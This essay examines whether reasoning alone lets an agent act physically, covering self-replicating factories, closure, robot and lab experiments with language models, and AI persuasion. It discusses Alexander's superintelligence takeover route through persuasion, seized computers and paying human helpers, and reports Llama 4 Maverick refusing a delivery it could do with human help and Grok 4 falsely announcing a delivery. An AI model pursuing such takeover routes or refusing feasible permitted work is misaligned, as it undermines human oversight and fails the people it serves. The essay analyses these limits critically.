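A broken arm changes what a person can reach, though it is not a trap. In most mathematical models, the agent's sensors and action set stay fixed while the world changes. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the fact that an embodied agent is part of its world. Its sensors, its limbs and whatever carries out its reasoning are physical, so events can damage or improve them. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated agent's eyesight gets worse unless it keeps finding some resource.

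They call a trap like death a terminal state. An agent has lost its "integrity" once it will reach a terminal state whatever it does. The person in the yard has lost integrity in this sense, though still alive and uninjured. An agent's "vulnerability" is the degree to which changes to its sensors, limbs or reasoning raise its chance of reaching a terminal state.

There are many degrees of loss between full health and death. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, while smashing the jar is not. If the person carving the spear cuts their hand and now works at half speed, the remaining three hours of carving take six, and their chance of finishing falls from 0.73 to 0.53. They still know as much and reason as well as before. But a blow to the head could reduce even a perfect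 reasoner's ability to reason.

The same openness to change that exposes an agent to losing a limb also lets it gain capabilities, for example through a prosthetic limb. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent sealed off from such changes would be safer but less able to adapt. They also argue that shared vulnerability could lead agents to care for one another, but this claim is much more speculative, and their definitions don't depend on it.

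### Von Neumann's constructor

An agent that can make new parts for itself can recover from some of these losses, and perhaps build up from very little. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine could build a copy of itself. Chapter 5 of NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a summer study held in 1980, describes his informal version. The machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape:

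1. It picks up a part and checks whether this is the one that the tape calls for. If not, it throws the part back and tries another.
2. It joins the right parts together in the order given until it has built a second machine like itself, with a blank tape.
3. It copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

Von Neumann's machine first follows the tape as instructions, and then copies it without interpreting it. This is how the third step answers the old objection that a machine's complete description of itself seems to need a description of that description, and so on forever.

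He also produced a rigorous version on an endless checkerboard, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that this board allows a universal constructor, a machine that can build any finite machine, including itself, from the available kinds of part, given an unlimited supply.

The proof settles a question of logic but leaves out most of what makes the task hard for a physical agent. The floating machine is supplied with parts that are already sophisticated. Von Neumann pointed out that complicated enough parts make the problem trivial. NASA gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. A machine on a bare plain would first have to make tools, then use them to make the parts.

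### Closure

Engineers use "closure" for the share of its own parts that a set of tools can make. NASA distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information, which require the system to make and assemble its parts, generate enough power, and control the work. The system must also make enough of each part, quickly enough. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, writes that complete closure also covers the tools that make the parts.

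This requirement could go on forever, since each new tool may need further tools. Suppose a factory has 1,000 parts, and making each part requires on average $m$ additional parts in new machinery. Those additional parts need machinery too, and so on, which gives a total of

$$1{,}000\,(1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = \frac{1{,}000}{1-m} \quad \text{if } m < 1$$

If $m$ is 0.5, the complete factory has 2,000 parts, and if $m$ is 0.9, it has 10,000. If $m$ is 1 or more, the total is infinite, so the factory can never be complete. One machine can make many kinds of part, which keeps $m$ down. Human industry as a whole has complete closure, because people and their machines make all the machines, but it covers the Earth and includes billions of people. According to the NASA study, nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

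### A factory that grows on the Moon

The 1980 study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would grow into a factory. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would extract elements from it, turn them into parts and assemble the parts into more machinery under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same design, estimate that the seed would take a year to set up, need about 1.7 megawatts of power, and then make 100 tons of its own components a year.

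Freitas and Zachary assumed that the seed would have a mass of 100 tons. They thought American rockets could deliver it, since four Apollo missions could carry about that much, and the figure lay between earlier estimates for other designs. They also found that some of the equipment could not shrink much further. For example, the smallest practical plant for treating soil with acid weighs about a ton, and the seed needs two such plants. They chose the replication time of one year in much the same way, and describe their figures as crude.

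If those figures were right, output would grow slowly at first and then very quickly. If the factory doubled its capacity every year after the first, it would have the capacity of 512 seeds at the end of year ten and could make about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary calculate that if every finished machine helped to build the next, output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years and some 4 billion after 18, which was close to the world's industrial output at the time.

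These sums assume complete closure. To see how much closure the soil itself allows, the team worked out how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. For a chemical element $n$ the amount is

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

where $O_n$ is the element's share of the machinery, $I_n$ its share of the soil and $E_n$ the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93. The soil they considered is 13.2% iron, so machinery that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The same soil contains only 14.4 parts of copper per million. If just 1% of the machinery is copper, the factory has to process about 750 kilograms. Since one load of soil can yield several elements, the scarcest one determines the total.

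| Basis for estimating what the machinery contains | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram for complete closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by the United States, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler list of non-fuel materials used in the United States in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil are enough for more than 90% closure, and nearly all the remaining effort goes into the last few per cent. If aluminium, which is plentiful on the Moon, can replace copper, the factory no longer needs those 750 kilograms of soil. By improving the design, better reasoning can therefore reduce the equipment and materials an agent needs to start with.

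But the table counts only chemical elements. Having enough silicon is a long way from having a working computer chip.

### The parts that still have to come from Earth

Studies cited by the NASA team found that space factories not designed to copy themselves could make 90 to 96% of certain products from local materials. The remaining 4 to 10%, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but difficult to make.

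Later designs have run into the same difficulty. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) calls nearly full closure "vastly easier to achieve than full closure", because making computer chips takes heavy, advanced equipment that would use up much of the industry's resources each time it copied itself. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms using current or near-term technology. They estimate that it could replicate 70% of its mass, but it would carry its microchips and other microelectronics from Earth. The available 3D printers for solar cells and electronics each weigh over 100 kilograms, more than the whole probe. Operators on Earth would also have to handle some navigation, so the probe would lack full information closure.

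A small missing share can stop growth that looks unlimited. If a factory has closure $c$ and receives $M$ tons of imported parts a year, it can build at most $M/(1-c)$ tons of new machinery a year. With 100 tons of imports:

| Closure | Most machinery the factory can build in a year |
|---|---|
| 70% | 333 tons |
| 90% | 1,000 tons |
| 96% | 2,500 tons |
| 99% | 10,000 tons |
| 100% | No limit from imports |

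At 96% closure, making 4 billion tons of machinery a year would require 160 million tons of imported parts. Without imports, even a factory with 99% closure would eventually stop because it would run out of an essential part it cannot make. Imports matter less for an agent that needs only a modest number of copies. Borgue and Hein think their partly replicating probe would start to become worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes.

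*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* suggests starting with simpler machines that cannot copy themselves and having each generation build a more advanced one. It predicts that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) holds that combining asteroid and lunar material would allow full physical closure, and that designers should therefore prefer simple technology. Both are proposals, and Borgue and Hein wrote in 2020 that self-replicating probes were still hypothetical and that the self-replicating robots built so far worked from prefabricated parts.

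A human body grows, repairs many of its injuries and, with a partner, produces new bodies, using only food, water and air from nature. Early humans could therefore spend hundreds of thousands of years working towards steel without importing anything. By contrast, Gloor's Stone Age computer would stop working when its first irreplaceable chip failed, even with a lasting power supply and full knowledge of how to make its own components.

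### What Deutsch's claim requires

The knowledge that Deutsch considers sufficient provides the information needed for closure, but the agent also needs matter, energy and a first set of tools that can make the next set. The universal constructor in his intergalactic example already has those tools and can replace its own parts, so it has complete closure when it arrives.

The NASA study describes a similar idea, which it calls a general product factory, that could make anything physically possible to make. It lists nine stages towards building one. In the first, a machine copies itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies. It does not copy itself from raw materials until the fourth. An agent with perfect knowledge would not need time to discover how to get from one stage to the next, but it would still need the parts for the first stage, and each stage would still take as long as the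 digging, smelting and assembly take.

Time limits even a constructor with complete closure. By the study's figures, copies of a single probe could visit the nearest million stars in about 10,000 years. The number of probes would grow exponentially at first, then more slowly because their travel speed would limit how fast they could spread.

Deutsch's claim is therefore compatible with an agent that knows everything relevant and never gets what it lacks. Two surgeons on an island without metal are in that position, and so is a person who needs three hours to finish a spear when the lion arrives during the second. Yudkowsky and Vinding could both accept these cases and still disagree about how little an agent can start with and still get the rest. Better designs would reduce what it needs at the start, as replacing copper with aluminium does, but nobody has measured by how much for an agent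 working alone.

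## Acting through other people and machines

An agent that cannot build what it lacks may know somebody who already has it. Getting others to act is the commonest way round a weak body, as when Stephen Hawking asks someone to lift his cat. It needs four things:

1. a channel, meaning some way to get a message to the helper
2. something to say or offer, such as a reason, a wage or a threat
3. willingness on the helper's part
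4. competence, which includes being able to act in time

The person in the yard cannot get help, because only the lion can hear them shout. If a keeper with a rifle stood on the wall, the person could call to the keeper, but the keeper would still have to be willing to shoot and able to hit a leaping lion within a second.

An agent's actions and sensors still limit what it can achieve when it has helpers. Speaking was always one of the actions available to the person, but its effect depends on the surroundings. The same words that achieve a great deal in a hospital achieve nothing in an empty yard, where no one can hear them.

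Suppose an agent can reach people only through a channel that works with probability 0.9, and each person who receives its request has a 0.5 chance of agreeing and then a 0.8 chance of succeeding. Asking one person works with probability 0.36. If one success is enough and people act independently, asking five works with probability 0.83. Asking more people cannot raise this above 0.9, because every request depends on the same channel. A better reasoner can raise the other two probabilities by writing a more convincing message or choosing more capable helpers, but it cannot get a message through when the channel is down.

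To act through a machine, an agent needs the owner's consent, a way to connect to the machine, and hardware that is good enough for the job.

### A mind with no limbs

Baumann and Gloor's conversation started from a sentence in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) about intelligence being our only advantage over lions. The FAQ also considers the objection that we need not fear a single superintelligence, since a single human among lions, with no materials for building technology, would be torn apart. Alexander replies that the superintelligence, unlike that human, would have the whole of human civilization to work through.

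Alexander describes a social route and a technological one. He treats persuasion as a skill like any other, which a superior mind could learn, and points out that Hitler took over a continent largely through oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices. On the technological route, a machine that gained control of enough computers could bargain with people for resources and use them to set up its own industry. To show how much someone can achieve online, Alexander cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to an internet forum and became a multibillionaire when others adopted it.

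In this argument, the agent starts with two of the four conditions, a channel and something to say, and the other two, willingness and competence, are expected to follow. Hitler and Nakamoto, whom Alexander calls lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do, are among the most extreme successes on record. Plenty of clever people have posted designs that nobody used. If one good design in 10,000 catches on, its success shows that such an outcome is possible, not that its author could have counted on it. Both men also depended on many willing people, and Hitler took more than a decade to reach power.

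Baumann distinguishes knowledge anyone can read from skills or tools that require a body, which makes the argument easier to test. The distinction suggests that a reasoner without a body will do well at tasks that consist of reading and writing, and badly at tasks that depend on unwritten know-how. Baumann also listed social skills and common sense among the things that might be very difficult for machines, though he thought a machine could transform society without mastering everything. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, are now the clearest real examples of reasoners with little or no body.

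### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic gave eight of its researchers and engineers a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. None of them had much experience with robots. The organizers randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude, the company's language model (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

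The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage came in connecting to the robot, which can be done in several ways. The team without Claude believed some wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest method too soon, and made no progress until the organizers offered a hint.

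The team without Claude wrote its steering program faster, although the program was clumsier to use. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organizer had to grab the robot. There were only two teams. All the participants used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have been unusually disoriented.

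Before the experiment, Anthropic checked whether the model could do the job alone, but it could not even connect to the robot. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with a newer version, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help.

| | Time for the four tasks that both human teams completed | Lines of code written |
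|---|---|---|
| Four people without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Four people with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 (average of three trials for the time) | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

These tasks consist almost entirely of reading documentation and writing code, so a model should do well at them according to Baumann's distinction. In 2025 the main bottleneck was working out how to use the hardware, and better reasoning largely removed it within a year.

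The model still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People steering by hand had fetched the ball after some practice, by watching where it rolled and adjusting each nudge. A researcher with more experience of robots also wrote a program that fetched the ball without a human steering. The robot was therefore capable of the task, but the model lacked the skill to control it.

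### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, ran a similar comparison indoors. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put six language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The robot had no arms, so people had to load and unload the tray. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, look at a map and exchange messages with people. Three human operators, who did not know the building or the tasks in advance, used the same tools through a web page.

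Each model tried each task five times.

| Task | Best model | Average of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels by the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which parcel holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
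| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, against 95% for people. The people used the same robot, so its lack of arms cannot explain the gap. The models had trouble reading maps and pictures and handling the parts of the task that involved people. For example, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot to its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have picked the butter up. An agent that works through other people has to check that they have done their part, so it needs a way to hear from them as well as a way to tell them things.

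Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake. It sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained that people would put things on its tray. It was right about its body but overlooked that it could deliver the butter with a person's help. Other models overestimated the robot and tried to drive it down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels.

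With five attempts per task, a difference of 20 percentage points between two models is a single success. The researchers also attributed the 60% for route planning to luck, because the robot had drifted round a corner after several failed attempts. People found waiting for confirmation difficult too, which suggests that the messaging system was part of the problem. Even so, these problems are too small to explain the overall gap. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had extra training for controlling robots, scored 27%, so that training did not close the gap.

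### One reasoner, several bodies

Both experiments compare different reasoners on the same robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) also gave the same models different bodies and ways of controlling them, mostly in simulation. They found that a model's score depended as much on the body and the controls as on the model.

In one set of tests, the language models had to do kitchen tasks with a robotic arm, such as putting a plate on a stove. When they chose each movement of the arm's hand themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. They did much better when they supervised a second program that had been trained specifically to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements, a skill the language models lacked.

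The program did better still without a supervisor on tasks it already knew. Every language model lowered its success rate on those tasks, partly by overruling movements that would have worked. Some of the models did help on three new tasks that the program could never complete alone, and Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest, completed a significant share.

Better information helped as well. The researchers gave the models a cursor they could move over the camera image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success on ten arm tasks from 6% to 32%. The models also steered a robot dog better when told which way it was facing. Letting the models reason for longer mostly made little difference. On navigation tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 however much it was allowed to reason. Mythos Preview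 was an exception, scoring between 40.2 and 54.1.

In these results, extra thinking by the same model seldom made up for poor orientation or a lack of practised skill. This doesn't rule out gains from better reasoning, because longer reasoning isn't necessarily better and newer models generally outperformed older ones.

The models were also too slow to control a robot in real time, so the researchers paused the simulation while a model chose its next move. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A physical robot controlled at that speed would fall before it received its first command.

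A drone experiment shows how failure at one step can spoil a long plan. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether 15 models could make a drone find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and compared the models with programs its staff had written with the help of coding software. In the best of ten simulated runs, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat those programs on every part except building a three-dimensional map from video. On average, it did so on three of the five. With the real drone, it followed people more closely than the staff's program did. But its poor map led it to fly at a wall where it had identified a doorway, and it never got from one room to another.

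### What robots can do and what they cost

Even a model with perfect control can do only what robots are built to do, and only if somebody pays for the robot. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* describes an Anthropic study of about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks in the United States. Some of the study's ratings of what robots can do are estimates made by Claude, an AI system.

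El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours, and that today's robots could technically do 74% of this work. But robots can do about half of all physical tasks only in places built around the machine, such as assembly lines, and they can't do 26% at all because those tasks need fine hand movements or balance. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of the work, such as packing by hand, where a robot costs \$45,400 a year and a worker \$49,000. For welding, cleaning and dishwashing, robots cost between 3.8 and nearly 6 times as much as people.

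Equipment costs have historically fallen by about 3% a year. At that rate, and with unchanged wages, a robot that costs 3.8 times as much as a worker would take about 44 years to become competitive. Some prices are falling much faster. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. But a low purchase price does not necessarily make a robot cheaper than a worker, since robot cleaners are often slower than people and can do only part of the job.

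Reports also differ on how good robot hands are. Hindustan Times claims that the best ones match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* accepts that some match ours in a single respect, such as the number of joints, but holds that none combines our flexibility, strength, sensitivity and reliability. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Companies have fitted thousands into a robot's fingertip, but these have not stood up to heavy use. These accounts are easier to reconcile if dexterity means what a hand can do in a good demonstration. Hindustan Times points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. It gives the example of OpenAI's language model Astra, which taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm, but one painting is little evidence of how reliably a model could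 do paid work.

### Borrowing a novice's hands

People are still cheaper than robots for most physical work, and their hands are better. A model could therefore supply the knowledge and leave the handling to a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested how well this works in a laboratory, in a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no lab experience. One group could use language models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet.

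The main measure was the share of people who completed a whole series of laboratory tasks. In the group with the models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. In one of the individual tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them. That difference may reflect some benefit, but it was not statistically significant either.

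Hands-on skill seems to have been the bottleneck. A novice with perfect instructions for handling small amounts of liquid can still spill them or contaminate the sample, and a model that cannot see the bench may be unable to identify the mistake. But only four or five people in each group completed the series, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The participants may also have asked the models poor questions. The models are now more than a year old, and over that period Claude went from failing to connect to a robot dog to connecting in minutes.

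Novices with a model did much better in Project Fetch, at least compared with the other team. The difference may be that people can do most of the work of programming a robot by typing what the model writes, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to turn the text into movements. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the Fetch participants were also professional researchers and engineers who used the model every day.

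### Getting people to agree

Skilled helpers are no use to an agent if they refuse. Hackenburg and others, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This supports Alexander's claim that persuasion is a skill a machine can learn, and it counts against Baumann's expectation that social skills would be among the last that machines acquire. It also seems at odds with Butter-Bench, in which models from 2025 failed to notice that a person had left the room, but the two tests measure different things. Persuading someone in conversation takes words, and the models have read a great many examples of those, while noticing that someone has left means connecting a camera image with what people expect of a delivery.

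For an agent that wants physical work done, people's willingness to donate is an encouraging but incomplete sign that they would agree to help. A donation takes a moment and commits the donor to nothing further. Spending a week building something for a stranger takes far more effort, and an employer, a friend or the police may talk the helper out of it during that week. Participants in an experiment have also agreed to have the conversation, while an agent outside one has to get people's attention first. Amodei's point about people resisting change applies here too.

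An agent may need much less persuasion if it can pay people to help. In an earlier Anthropic project, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and people who had already agreed to help did the physical work. Services such as RentAHuman, launched in 2026, are meant to let software agents find strangers and pay them for errands and other physical tasks.

The number of people who register with such a service shows only how many would consider the work, not whether agents have jobs to give them or whether anybody did the jobs well. A much better measure of how far software can act through people it hires would be the number of completed and paid jobs, excluding those that a human customer ordered through an agent. The agent would still need a way to check the work, as the robot with the butter did. It would also need money, which it would have to earn or get a person's permission to spend.
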